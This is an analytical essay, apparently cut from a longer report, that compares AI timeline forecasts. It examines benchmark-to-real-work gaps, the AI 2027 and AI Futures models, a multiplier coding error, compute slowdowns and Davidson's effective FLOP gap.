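SWE-bench Verified shows how a measure can lose its value. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and developers soon began reporting scores on it with each new frontier model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of its problems in training. The problem the critic describes is broader, because a company can also train on similar tasks without using the benchmark's own. In both cases, scores can rise faster than the ability to do other work.

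A difference in growth rates would matter more than the size of today's gap. If the horizon on real work is 3.6 doublings behind the benchmark horizon and grows half as fast, it will be 8.1 doublings behind after nine more benchmark doublings. If both horizons grow at the same rate, it will still be 3.6 doublings behind.

METR's study of maintainers is the best available test of whether the merge rate is rising more slowly than the test score, but it is too small to settle the question. The merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had set a record at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The confidence interval for the doubling times of the two horizons was so wide that METR doesn't take that result seriously.

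The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code show that at least one skill outside SWE-bench's tests was improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests don't score. GPT-5 did well on the tests but wrote much worse code than Anthropic's models by the maintainers' standards. Companies can evidently improve code quality if they work on it, but a high test score doesn't guarantee that they have.

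METR's 2025 study suggested that if language models can reliably judge documentation or code quality, companies might train on those judgements instead of automatic tests. They could then measure skills that are now part of the gap. The critic's argument applies to a skill only until somebody finds a good enough way to score it, but it's hard to predict how long that will take for something like taste.

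Another critic objected that people are bad at listing what a job requires. People name a few gaps, AI closes those, and then people notice new ones. For example, many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that, for earlier benchmarks, it had usually been clearer that an AI that solved them would still be nowhere near able to do the job. But he accepted that the history was a reason for caution.

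Research since April 2025 gives this objection some support. Lifland and Jurkovic's breakdown had no separate entry for code that works but a maintainer would reject. They might have counted such code under poor feedback, but METR found it even on small issues with clear instructions, where the breakdown would suggest little difficulty.

### An allowance for the unknown, and the case that benchmarks understate ability

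Lifland and Jurkovic's allowance for unlisted difficulties partly answers this objection, since a forecaster who omits a gap because they think nobody can estimate it has in effect set it to zero. But no track record shows how large the allowance should be.

Their wide intervals express ignorance fairly, but they don't correct a bias. If unmeasured skills improve at half the rate of measured ones, the median estimate should double for every part of the gap that a forecaster estimated from benchmark progress. That would raise the allowance for large codebases, which Lifland based on the doubling time of benchmark horizons. The allowance for cost would change much less, because prices are easy to measure and companies have a strong incentive to lower them.

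Benchmarks could also understate what AI can do. Besides finding contamination, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. METR had checked a small sample and found a valid patch among the failures for only one issue in 27, so it assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed. If OpenAI's result applies widely to the issues METR used, some of those patches were acceptable, and models' true horizons are longer by either standard.

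Forecasters have also underestimated benchmark progress. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster reports that by early March, her mid-January forecast for the 50% time horizon on software tasks in 2026 already looked too conservative. This is a reason to expect AI to reach the required horizon sooner, but not to expect a smaller gap after that, since the critics agree that benchmark scores are rising fast.

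According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to make a jump in AI research similar to the one it made in mathematics, where it went in a few years from failing at simple arithmetic to solving a famous open problem. His reason is that the two kinds of work have much in common. If he is right, today's low success rates on real research tasks are a poor guide to how long the gap will last. But a mathematician can often check a proof without knowing how the AI found it, whereas a research team may need months to learn whether an idea works. The comparison with mathematics is most convincing for the parts of AI research with quick, reliable feedback, which are also the parts that benchmarks already cover best.

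## From the size of a gap to the time needed to cross it

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, turning a gap into calendar time takes one division:

crossing time = gap in OOMs / OOMs gained per year

In the AI Futures Model, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 4 OOMs apart. Spread over 29 months, that is about 1.65 OOMs a year. At that rate, one OOM takes a little over seven months, and a gap of 1 to 3 OOMs, the rough range for today's models, takes 7 to 22 months.

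The same rate can be used to convert the AI 2027 gaps roughly into OOMs. Lifland and Jurkovic measured these gaps in 2024-months, or months of progress at the 2024 rate. The table adds up the published medians.

| Forecaster | The six gap parts, 2024-months | In OOMs | With horizon growth included, 2024-months | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 24.5 | 3.4 | 42.5 | 5.9 |
| Jurkovic | 16.6 | 2.3 | 32.6 | 4.5 |
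| FutureSearch | 61.9 | 8.5 | 74.6 | 10.3 |

This assumes that progress in 2024 matched the average over the 29 months. It also counts the cost-and-speed part as added capability, although that part is a forecast of how fast prices fall. An Automated Coder needs less of that part, and without it Lifland's gap shrinks to about 2.4 OOMs.

Other models use other rates. In the simpler model that Thomas Kwa built at METR, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and compute 2.6-fold. Their combined growth is 13-fold, or 1.1 OOMs, a year, so an OOM takes about 11 months. But a forecaster can't simply divide a gap from one model by a rate from another, because the size of the gap in OOMs also depends on the rate. At Kwa's rate, a horizon doubling that takes 5.5 months corresponds to 0.5 OOMs instead of 0.75, so the 3.6 doublings between METR's horizons and OpenAI's research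 tasks come to 1.8 OOMs instead of 2.7. Each gap takes about 20 months to cross at its own rate. As long as growth is constant and the forecaster uses one rate throughout, the choice of rate doesn't change the time.

The AI Futures Model broke this rule until August 2026. It set the requirement using a humans-only simulation but ran the forecast with AI's help included. If AI was already making effective compute grow 20% faster than it would with humans alone, every crossing time came out a sixth too short. The AI Futures Project corrected this in its August 2026 update, explaining that the old approximation had become increasingly false as AI began to speed up research.

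### Adding the parts

Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation draws a size for each part of the gap from a lognormal distribution and adds up the sizes. The draws have a correlation of 0.7, because an AI that has trouble with one part will probably have trouble with the others. In a run where working without tests takes unusually long, handling large codebases and unlisted difficulties usually does too.

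The totals in the table above are sums of medians, which are lower than the median of the sum because lognormal distributions have long right tails. Lifland's median for feedback loops is 6 months, but his mean is about 21, because the values in a few runs are very large. In most runs, at least one of the six parts is far above its median, and the others can't offset it, since a part with a 6-month median can be at most 6 months below it.

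The size of this effect depends on how strongly the six parts are correlated. With perfect correlation, the medians would add exactly, giving a median total of 24.5 months for Lifland. With a correlation of 0.7, his published intervals imply a median of about 30 months, and if the parts were independent, it would be around 40. The mean is about 68 months in every case. A higher correlation lowers the median but makes very short and very long totals more common. With perfect correlation, Lifland's 80% interval for the six parts combined would run from 4 months to more than 12 years.

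FutureSearch's total is 62 months, but the geometric means of its intervals add up to only 46, so the simulation may have used a much smaller gap than the table suggests.

A forum post, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, added the medians and got between 30 and 75 months from RE-Bench saturation to the superhuman coder. It acknowledged in a footnote that this was sloppy and that the total probably wasn't a median. The post called these months "human-only, software-only" time, the time people would need without AI's help or more compute. Lifland first took the totals for calendar time, because they were close to the forecast's final results. He then agreed that they weren't calendar time, but pointed out that they weren't software-only either, because a 2024-month includes the growth in compute that companies achieved in a month of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that this growth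 accounted for half of all progress.

A gap of 42 2024-months could take more or less than 42 calendar months to cross. Help from AI shortens the crossing, and slower growth in compute or research staff lengthens it. The simulation also subtracts about a month at the end, because AI companies have more capable models internally than the public ones on which the estimates are based.

### How much AI speeds up its own arrival

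Lifland and Jurkovic describe AI's help with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone. Lifland's median multiplier for a superhuman coder is 8.5, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's is 5.5. Between today's multiplier m₀ and the superhuman coder's m₁, they meant the part above 1 to grow exponentially:

m(x) = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))ˣ

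Here x is the share of the 2024-months already completed. Their code left out the subtraction and addition of 1, and instead computed

m(x) = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)ˣ

The two formulas agree at the start and end but differ in between. With m₀ = 1.1 and m₁ = 8.5, the intended multiplier halfway is 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The last two columns give the overall pace of progress, in 2024-months per calendar month, if only the algorithmic half speeds up.

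| Share completed | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code | Intended pace | Pace in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 | 1.15 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 | 1.43 | 2.03 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 | 2.27 | 3.05 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

Lifland's 42.5 2024-months take about 28 calendar months at the intended pace, but 22 with the error. In the full simulation, which also includes runs with much larger gaps and slower growth after 2028, the error brought the median date of the superhuman coder forward by about 9 months.

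Even with the right formula, most of the speedup comes late. The first half of the gap takes 18 of the 28 months to cross. Doubling m₁ therefore changes the forecast date less than one might expect, because the highest multipliers apply only when little of the gap is left.

Fixing the code doesn't show that the intended formula was right. When the AI Futures Project compared its new model with the old one in December 2025, it found that the error explained only half of the difference in how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. The rest came from the old model's interpolation, which was more optimistic than the new model even when coded as intended.

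Amdahl's law is one reason to expect less help along the way. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f)

Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. The forum post argued that AI research also involves tasks such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that the slowest of these would hold back the others. AI 2027's forecasters had answered that choosing better experiments could make up for slow implementation. The post replied that progress isn't simply the product of experiment choice and implementation speed.

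In the comments, an AI 2027 author said that their analysis already accounted for such bottlenecks. The post's author later agreed that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding how much work the milestones cover. That answers the objection for the later milestones, where AI does nearly everything, but is less reassuring for the superhuman coder, which by definition only has to code. A multiplier of 8.5 is easier to believe because Lifland and Jurkovic also expected the first superhuman coder to be at least as good as the median researcher at choosing experiments.

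Kwa's model applies Amdahl's law to labour, then raises the result to a power α, because ten times as much labour doesn't make research ten times as fast when researchers are short of compute. His ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35. Automating half of the work then speeds up software research by a factor of 1.07 to 1.27, and automating 90% speeds it up by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2. To reach the factor of 1.87 that Lifland and Jurkovic intended at the halfway point, AI would have to automate at least 83% of the work.

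### Diminishing returns to research

The April 2025 simulation also assumed that a lasting speedup in research produces a lasting speedup in progress. If AI doubled the rate of software research and never improved again, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

In his May 2025 update, Lifland assumed instead that each doubling of cumulative research effort gives the same amount of progress. Suppose this total normally doubles every year, and a new AI then doubles the effort added each year. After one year the total is 3 times its starting level instead of 2, after two years 7 times instead of 4, and after three years 15 times instead of 8. The AI has then put research ahead by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 years of ordinary progress, respectively, and the lead never exceeds one year. Under the old assumption, the lead would have grown by a full year every year.

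This was the largest of Lifland's May corrections. It made the median 8 months later in the benchmarks-and-gaps model and 13 months later in the time-horizon-extension model. In the AI Futures Project's subsequent comparison, the new model's date for the superhuman coder is five years later than the old model's, and diminishing returns and the lower intermediate uplift together account for about two of those years.

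AI must therefore keep getting more useful as the gap is crossed for progress to continue at twice its old pace. How quickly AI becomes more useful depends on how the timeline model relates automation to effective compute.

### Why a larger gap delays the milestone twice

In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The developers fix one point on the curve by choosing today's share to match their estimate of today's coding uplift. They fix another by requiring the share to reach 100% at the effective compute of the Automated Coder. The curve's ceiling is 105% because a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% would never reach 100%.

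Adding a gap moves the second point further away and leaves the first where it is. This flattens the curve, so AI automates less at every level of effective compute between the two points. In the earlier example, the required horizon is 3 OOMs away and the gap is 1.5 OOMs. We also assume here that AI automates 40% of coding tasks today.

| OOMs from today | Share automated, no gap | Share automated, 1.5-OOM gap |
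|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 91% | 78% |
| 3 | 100% | 91% |
| 4.5 | – | 100% |

A gap of 2 OOMs raises the share of tasks left for people from 9% to 22%. By Amdahl's law, AI then multiplies their coding labour by about 4.5, instead of by more than 10. The gap therefore adds to the effective compute the company needs and also slows its progress through the amount it needed anyway.

The AI 2027 interpolation has the same property because it sets the multiplier by the share of the total completed. It also makes the two delays easy to separate. With multipliers rising from 1.1 to 8.5 as intended, 3 OOMs take about 14 months and 4.5 OOMs take about 21, so the gap adds 7 months. If the gap didn't affect the multiplier over the first 3 OOMs, and the company crossed the last 1.5 at the superhuman coder's pace, the gap would add only 2 months. Slower acceleration accounts for the other 5.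 Without any help from AI, the gap would add 11 months. These figures leave out diminishing returns, which would lengthen all of them.

Whether the second delay is realistic depends on why the forecaster added a gap. If benchmarks overstate how useful AI is for all kinds of coding, AI will probably automate less at every stage, and the curve should be flatter. But if the forecaster thinks AI will soon do nearly everything and then take much longer to learn a few remaining tasks, such as working out what a vague request means, the gap should lengthen the end of the curve without lowering the middle much.

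The model can represent this too, because the shape of the curve is separate from the Automated Coder's requirement. With a ceiling of 101% instead of 105%, and the same gap, AI would automate 87% of coding at 2 OOMs, close to the 91% it would reach without a gap. Kwa calls the default of 105% somewhat arbitrary, and the choice matters when adding a gap because the ceiling affects how much of the second delay remains. Changing the requirement while keeping the default shape amounts to assuming that the gap affects every kind of coding task.

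### Slower growth in compute and research staff

A gap also takes longer to cross if AI companies can't keep adding compute and researchers at the present rate. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that growth in compute would halve from 2029, because investment can't keep rising so fast, and that the human contribution to progress would halve from about 2028 as hiring slowed.

The simulation takes the geometric mean of two estimates of how the hiring slowdown affects research that AI is already speeding up. The first assumes that AI multiplies what people do, so halving the human contribution halves the total rate of progress. The second assumes that AI's work adds to theirs, so the total falls by only half of the original human rate. When humans and AI together progress at three times the original human rate, the first estimate is 1.5 and the second is 2.5, so the simulation uses about 1.9. A company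 with no help from AI would drop from 1 to 0.5, which is proportionally a larger slowdown than for a company whose AI already does much of the research.

In Kwa's model, both inputs also slow down at about the same time. The research workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and from 2030 its annual growth factor falls gradually from 2 to 1.25 in 2058.

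Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to time horizons if compute were the only input that mattered. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experiment compute. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the horizon is a power of effective compute, which gives

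growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. Slower spending reduces both training compute and the experiments that improve algorithms, so software progress can't make up the difference.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the horizon levels off somewhat at the top of the range. They also inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

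They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because it is shorter today, so more of its growth comes after 2028.

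The slowdown can also affect the gap, because the gap comes after the required horizon. Suppose growth in effective compute halves in January 2029, from 1.65 OOMs a year to about 0.8. A company that starts to cross a gap of 2.7 OOMs in January 2027 finishes in 20 months, before the slowdown. One that starts in January 2028 needs 27 months, and one that starts in January 2029 needs 39. Anything that delays the required horizon can therefore also lengthen the time needed to cross the gap.

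The weakest assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model is that labour makes no difference, which rules out any acceleration from AI researchers, however capable they become. This is hard to reconcile with METR's October 2026 assessment, in which METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model and find that the same rule holds if growth in their number slows along with growth in compute. But AI could make the supply of research labour grow faster just as spending slows. The delays in the model are therefore best read as a forecast for a world where AI can't offset the slowdown.

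The AI Futures Model allows for both effects. According to the project's comparison with the AI 2027 model, lower projections for compute and staff delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about one year, and counting experiment compute as an input to research added about another year. The compute projections may now be too low. As of August 2026, the project hadn't updated them since December, and one of its forecasters had come to expect more investment in AI than he had in December.

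The slowdown also makes later dates harder to forecast precisely than earlier ones. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, compute and staff grow more slowly the further into the future the model projects, which spreads the uncertainty over more years. At 1.65 OOMs a year, a forecaster who is unsure of the gap by 1 OOM is unsure of the date by about 7 months. At half that rate, the uncertainty is more than 14 months.

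## How far the choice moves forecast dates

Lifland ran both AI 2027 models with his own numbers in April 2025, and again in May after correcting them. The results are the closest thing to a comparison of forecasts with and without explicit gaps. The table gives the dates that Lifland and Jurkovic published for the superhuman coder (SC). These are the models' output, before the forecasters adjusted any dates by judgement.

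| Forecaster and model | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, horizon only, April | Oct 2025 | Aug 2027 | 2039 |
| Lifland, with gaps, April | Dec 2025 | Dec 2028 | After 2050 |
| Lifland, horizon only, May | Apr 2026 | Feb 2029 | 2052 |
| Lifland, with gaps, May | Feb 2026 | Mar 2030 | 2095 |
| Jurkovic, horizon only, April | 2025 | 2027 | 2033 |
| Jurkovic, with gaps, April | 2025 | 2027 | 2044 |
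| FutureSearch, with gaps, April | 2026 | 2032 | After 2050 |

With gaps, Lifland's median is 16 months later in the April runs and 13 months later in the May runs, while Jurkovic's stays in the same year. The most likely year also moves little. In Lifland's May runs, it is 2027 without gaps, and 2027 and 2028 are about equally likely with gaps.

The forecasters themselves expected later dates than these outputs. In April, Lifland's overall median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. Lifland later said he had moved his date back because he expected the model to have faults he didn't know about. This put his median more than a year after the gaps model's, an effect similar to adding another gap to the model.

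### Two models that differ in more than the gap

Lifland's horizon-only model already includes most of the gap's difficulty in its 10-year requirement, so the 16 months don't measure how much time the gap itself adds. Reaching that requirement takes 73 months under exponential growth or 37 under superexponential growth, and cost and speed add 4 months to each, for totals of 77 and 41. In the gaps model, RE-Bench saturation is about 22 months away and the remaining work takes 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress, for a total of about 64. Before AI speeds up the work, the gaps model therefore takes longer than the superexponential version of the horizon model and less time than the exponential one.

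Lifland's May corrections didn't change the gap estimates, but several moved the horizon-only and gaps medians by different amounts. Making superexponential growth more likely as horizons lengthened moved the horizon-only median 5 months later and the gaps median 1 month earlier. His new schedule for research staff added 4 months to the gaps median and his new schedule for compute added 2, but neither affected the horizon-only median. More of the gaps model's runs last beyond 2028, when slower growth matters. Lifland warns that these effects are accurate only to a month or two, but they are still large compared with a 16-month difference.

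FutureSearch's forecast used the same distribution for RE-Bench saturation as Lifland's, so their medians differ mainly because of what comes after saturation. FutureSearch's estimates for that period add up to 32 more 2024-months than Lifland's, and its median is at least three years later. If AI sped up research as much as the April code assumed, those extra 2024-months would take only about 17 calendar months. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the assumed slowdown in compute and hiring, since a longer period after saturation extends further into the slowdown. The wide intervals also push the median above the sum of the individual estimates.

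The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect of Lifland's own gap. In the gaps model, AI's help depends on the share of the work already completed, so the crossing time is proportional to the total work. Removing the six gap parts, or 24.5 2024-months, would bring the date forward by about 13 months with the April code and 16 with the formula he intended. These figures use median estimates and ignore the slowdown after 2028. They happen to be close to the published differences, but they are for a different change, in which the model keeps a required horizon of about a month and has no gap.

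### A calculation for the gap alone

The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have published a run of its newer model that changes only the optional gap. The table below is a simple calculation, not model output. It assumes AI reaches the required horizon on 1 January 2030, and that effective compute then grows at a constant 1.65 OOMs a year, half that rate or twice that rate.

| Gap | Halved rate | Constant rate | Doubled rate |
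|---|---|---|---|
| 0 OOMs | Jan 2030 | Jan 2030 | Jan 2030 |
| 1 OOM | Mar 2031 | Aug 2030 | Apr 2030 |
| 2 OOMs | Jun 2032 | Mar 2031 | Aug 2030 |
| 4 OOMs | Nov 2034 | Jun 2032 | Mar 2031 |

Assuming a gap of 4 OOMs instead of no gap delays the forecast date by about 15 months if the growth rate of effective compute doubles, and by nearly five years if it halves. The size of the gap therefore matters most to people who expect slow progress.

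The table treats the gap as a separate period at the end. If AI's help instead grows along the path Lifland and Jurkovic intended, each OOM of gap adds about 5 months, including the delay it causes before AI reaches the required horizon. A gap of 4 OOMs would then add about 19 months, between the values in the constant and doubled columns.

### The late tail moves most

In Lifland's May runs, the gaps model's median was 13 months later than the horizon model's, but its 90th percentile was 43 years later. Its 10th percentile was two months earlier. All four of his 10th-percentile dates have now passed without a superhuman coder. Adding gaps had the same kind of effect on Jurkovic's forecast, leaving his median in 2027 but moving his 90th percentile from 2033 to 2044.

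Much of this comes from the wide intervals on Lifland's six gap estimates. Their lower ends add up to about 4 months of work at the 2024 pace, and their upper ends add up to 151. A company that finds every gap hard to close will still be working long after growth in compute and staff has halved, and at half the 2024 pace, 151 months of work take 25 years. AI's help would shorten that, but AI also becomes useful more slowly in such a run. These runs come up fairly often because the simulation correlates the gaps.

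Some of the 43 years come from other parts of the gaps model. Lifland's interval for horizon growth alone extends to 144 months, and his interval for RE-Bench saturation runs to 2031. But a longer required horizon would be unlikely to produce such a tail in a superexponential run. In the earlier worked example, requiring an infinite horizon instead of a 10-year one adds only 8 months.

The two models give nearly the same answer for how soon a superhuman coder could plausibly arrive, but the choice between them matters when planning for the possibility that it takes several decades. The horizon-only model gives a 10% chance that there is still no superhuman coder in 2052, while the gaps model gives the same chance for 2095.

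### The December 2025 medians

In December 2025, Lifland's run of the AI Futures Model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder (AC). His own forecast was mid-2032, mainly because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. The same adjustment moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, and his adjusted 10th percentile was mid-2027. Kokotajlo's run gave 2029, which he moved to 2030.

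Adding a gap to Lifland's adjusted date may double-count it, because his adjustment already allows for unknown faults. Adding the gap to the model's unadjusted output avoids that problem.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror for comparing the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's output for median parameters. The newspapers also presented Lifland's settings, then the default on the website, as Kokotajlo's view. A most likely year and a median can be far apart even within one forecast. In Lifland's May 2025 run with gaps, the most likely years were 2027 and 2028 but the median was 2030, so comparing one with the other creates an apparent delay of two years or more even if the forecast hasn't changed.

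With median parameters and superexponential growth in both, the old horizon-only model forecast the SC for January 2027 and the new model forecast it for December 2031, a delay of about five years. Part of the delay comes from changes in how the new model handles research and its inputs. New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend, account for about one of the five years, and none of the delay comes from a larger gap.

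### Assumptions that matter more than the gap

According to Kwa's notes on the developers' sensitivity analysis, the AC's date is very sensitive to how superexponential the horizon trend is, and also sensitive to the current doubling time and the required horizon. He doesn't list the optional gap among these factors.

One of the developers tried some of these changes on the model's website. Raising the doubling difficulty growth factor, f, to 0.99 moved the AC's forecast arrival to January 2040. Lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months gave almost the same date, December 2039. Raising the required horizon to the website's maximum couldn't delay the AC that far. Even with f also raised to 0.95, the forecast was July 2038.

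Kokotajlo also considered a purely exponential trend, with f equal to 1. With his other settings unchanged, this delays the AC by about five years, to 2034. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the AC arrives in 2030. METR reports a much wider range, from 2028 to 2049, from changing f alone.

The table puts these results beside the published comparisons of gaps. All the dates are model output.

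| Change | Milestone | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps model instead of horizon-only model, Lifland, April 2025 | SC | Aug 2027 | Dec 2028 | 16 months |
| The same change, May 2025 | SC | Feb 2029 | Mar 2030 | 13 months |
| FutureSearch's estimates instead of Lifland's | SC | Dec 2028 | 2032 | 3–4 years |
| Exponential growth, old horizon-only model | SC | Jan 2027 | Sep 2028 | 20 months |
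| Exponential growth, Kokotajlo's settings | AC | 2029 | 2034 | About 5 years |
| Exponential growth and four-month doublings, Kokotajlo's settings | AC | 2029 | 2030 | About 1 year |
| f varied over METR's range | AC | 2028 | 2049 | 21 years |

If effective compute keeps growing at 1.65 OOMs a year, the gap would have to exceed 8 OOMs to delay the AC by five years, the delay Kokotajlo gets from an exponential trend. If growth halves, a gap of about 4 OOMs is enough.

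The choice of f can move the date this far because it changes how much effective compute every doubling requires, and because effective compute grows more slowly in later years. In the earlier example, AI has a four-hour horizon in mid-2026 and needs one of 130 work-years, which requires 6.1 OOMs of effective compute at f = 0.9 and 12 OOMs at f = 1. If effective compute grows by 1.65 OOMs a year until January 2029 and half as fast afterwards, AI reaches the required horizon in mid-2031 at f = 0.9 and in mid-2038 at f = 1. Adding a gap of 2 OOMs delays either date by about two and a half years. This calculation leaves out AI's contribution to research.

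Other settings also affect the forecast date. Published dates for f = 1 include 2034 from Kokotajlo, 2042 from a user of the website, and 2049 at the end of METR's range. Kokotajlo required a horizon of three years at the time, while Lifland required 125. Under exponential growth, that difference is more than five full-length doublings, many of which would come after compute growth starts to slow.

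A forecaster who lowers f may need to add a gap to keep the same belief about the AC, so f and the gap aren't independent sources of uncertainty. In the 130-work-year example, lowering f to 0.9 could require a gap of up to 5.9 OOMs, which would keep the date in mid-2038. Part of METR's 21-year range may therefore come from changing f without adjusting the gap. Estimating how much would require knowing why each forecaster chose their required horizon.

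METR's simpler model has no time horizons, and its dates are less sensitive to any single parameter. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. The parameter most like a gap is the amount of effective compute needed to automate more of the work. If going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 99% therefore takes about 7 OOMs, the median moves to around 2036. Setting the difficulty of further software improvements near the top of its range gives 2034. This narrower spread depends on the ranges Kwa chose, which he calls educated guesses. So although a model can do without f, the narrower spread isn't evidence that anyone knows the remaining requirement more precisely.

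### The April 2026 revision

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's personal AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. Kokotajlo's late-2029 starting point is slightly earlier than the 2030 he had given as his own view in December.

Part of Kokotajlo's shift came from lowering his required horizon from three years to one, which is a new judgement about what the AC needs. By a rough calculation, this removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take almost 9 months under exponential growth with a doubling time of 5.5 months. That is about half of the shift. If f is 0.9, the last doublings before the requirement are much faster, and the cut saves only about 3 months, or less than a fifth of the shift. Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential trend, so the smaller figure is probably closer. Most of the shift would then have come from new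 evidence or from other settings.

A faster horizon trend could explain much of the remainder, because in December Kokotajlo's date had responded strongly to the doubling time. He also wrote then that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he planned to revisit his forecast within one to three months. Some of his apparent response to the events of early 2026 may therefore reflect things he already knew.

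The forecasts have since moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines in August, after adding other kinds of evidence to the model. In November, it announced in the headline of another update that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 after all.

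## Setting the requirement from uplift, revenue or task automation

One parameter of the horizon trend can move the forecast date by two decades, so some forecasters have tried to set the effective-compute requirement without time horizons. They extrapolate how much work AI can automate, how much it speeds up programmers, or how much money it earns. Nobody has observed an AI that does all of a company's coding, so each method still relies on a guess about what that would require.

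### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Tom Davidson published his Full Takeoff Model through Open Philanthropy in 2023, two years before METR proposed time horizons. He ranked AI by the share of cognitive tasks it can readily perform, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably adapt its work to the AI within a year if it made this a priority. His effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all of these tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, but he considers 1 to 8 plausible.

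He first set an upper limit on the gap. His median estimate was that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he thought 10²⁷ FLOP wouldn't be enough for AI to do 20% of the tasks. The gap therefore had to be less than 9 orders of magnitude.

Within that limit, Davidson's evidence was indirect. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or 300 × 300 = 90,000 times as much compute (about 5 OOMs). Brain sizes suggested a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 points, which he thought would be enough to cross the gap. If a model ten times as large needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is 2 OOMs. He calls this extrapolation heroic, and it ignores the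 possibility that AI becomes very good at some tasks long before others.

The gap is more than 5 OOMs if AI can learn the first 20% of tasks by practising on ten-second problems but needs month-long problems for the rest. It is smaller if companies find it hard to hand over only part of a job, because an AI that can take on 20% of tasks in practice may then already be close to doing the whole job. Davidson chose 4 OOMs as a compromise. He had no evidence from watching AI automate work, because in 2023 it had automated very little.

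His gap starts when AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work and ends when it can do all of it, including law, management and medicine. The gap in the AI Futures Model comes after the required horizon. It starts when AI is already very good at benchmark coding tasks and ends when it can do the rest of a company's coding. Both estimates come to a few OOMs, but this is a coincidence, because they measure different gaps.

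A larger gap makes the forecast date later in the AI Futures Model, because it moves the end point, but earlier in Davidson's model. Davidson sets the end point separately, at 10³⁶ FLOP in his central scenario, so a 4-OOM gap puts the 20% mark at 10³². Widening the gap to 6 OOMs lowers that mark to 10³⁰ without moving the end point, so AI starts to help with research earlier and full automation arrives sooner. The 10³⁶ FLOP end point is the closest equivalent in Davidson's model to a required horizon plus a gap. He took it from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast based partly on the computing power of the human brain.

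Davidson expected human investment alone to add an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, so 4 OOMs would take 8 years. His full simulation gave 12 years without AI's help and 5 with it. When he varied all the inputs, the median fell to about 3 years. The model's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, which already feels late according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* One likely reason is that Davidson modeled software efficiency as doubling every 2.5 years, or about 0.12 OOMs a year, while Kwa's estimate for January 2026 is 0.7 OOMs a year.

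Epoch AI's GATE model also includes feedback from AI's effects on the wider economy to AI progress. Such a model can forecast growth and investment as well as automation, but the effective compute required for each further increase in automation is still an assumption.

### A direct automation curve

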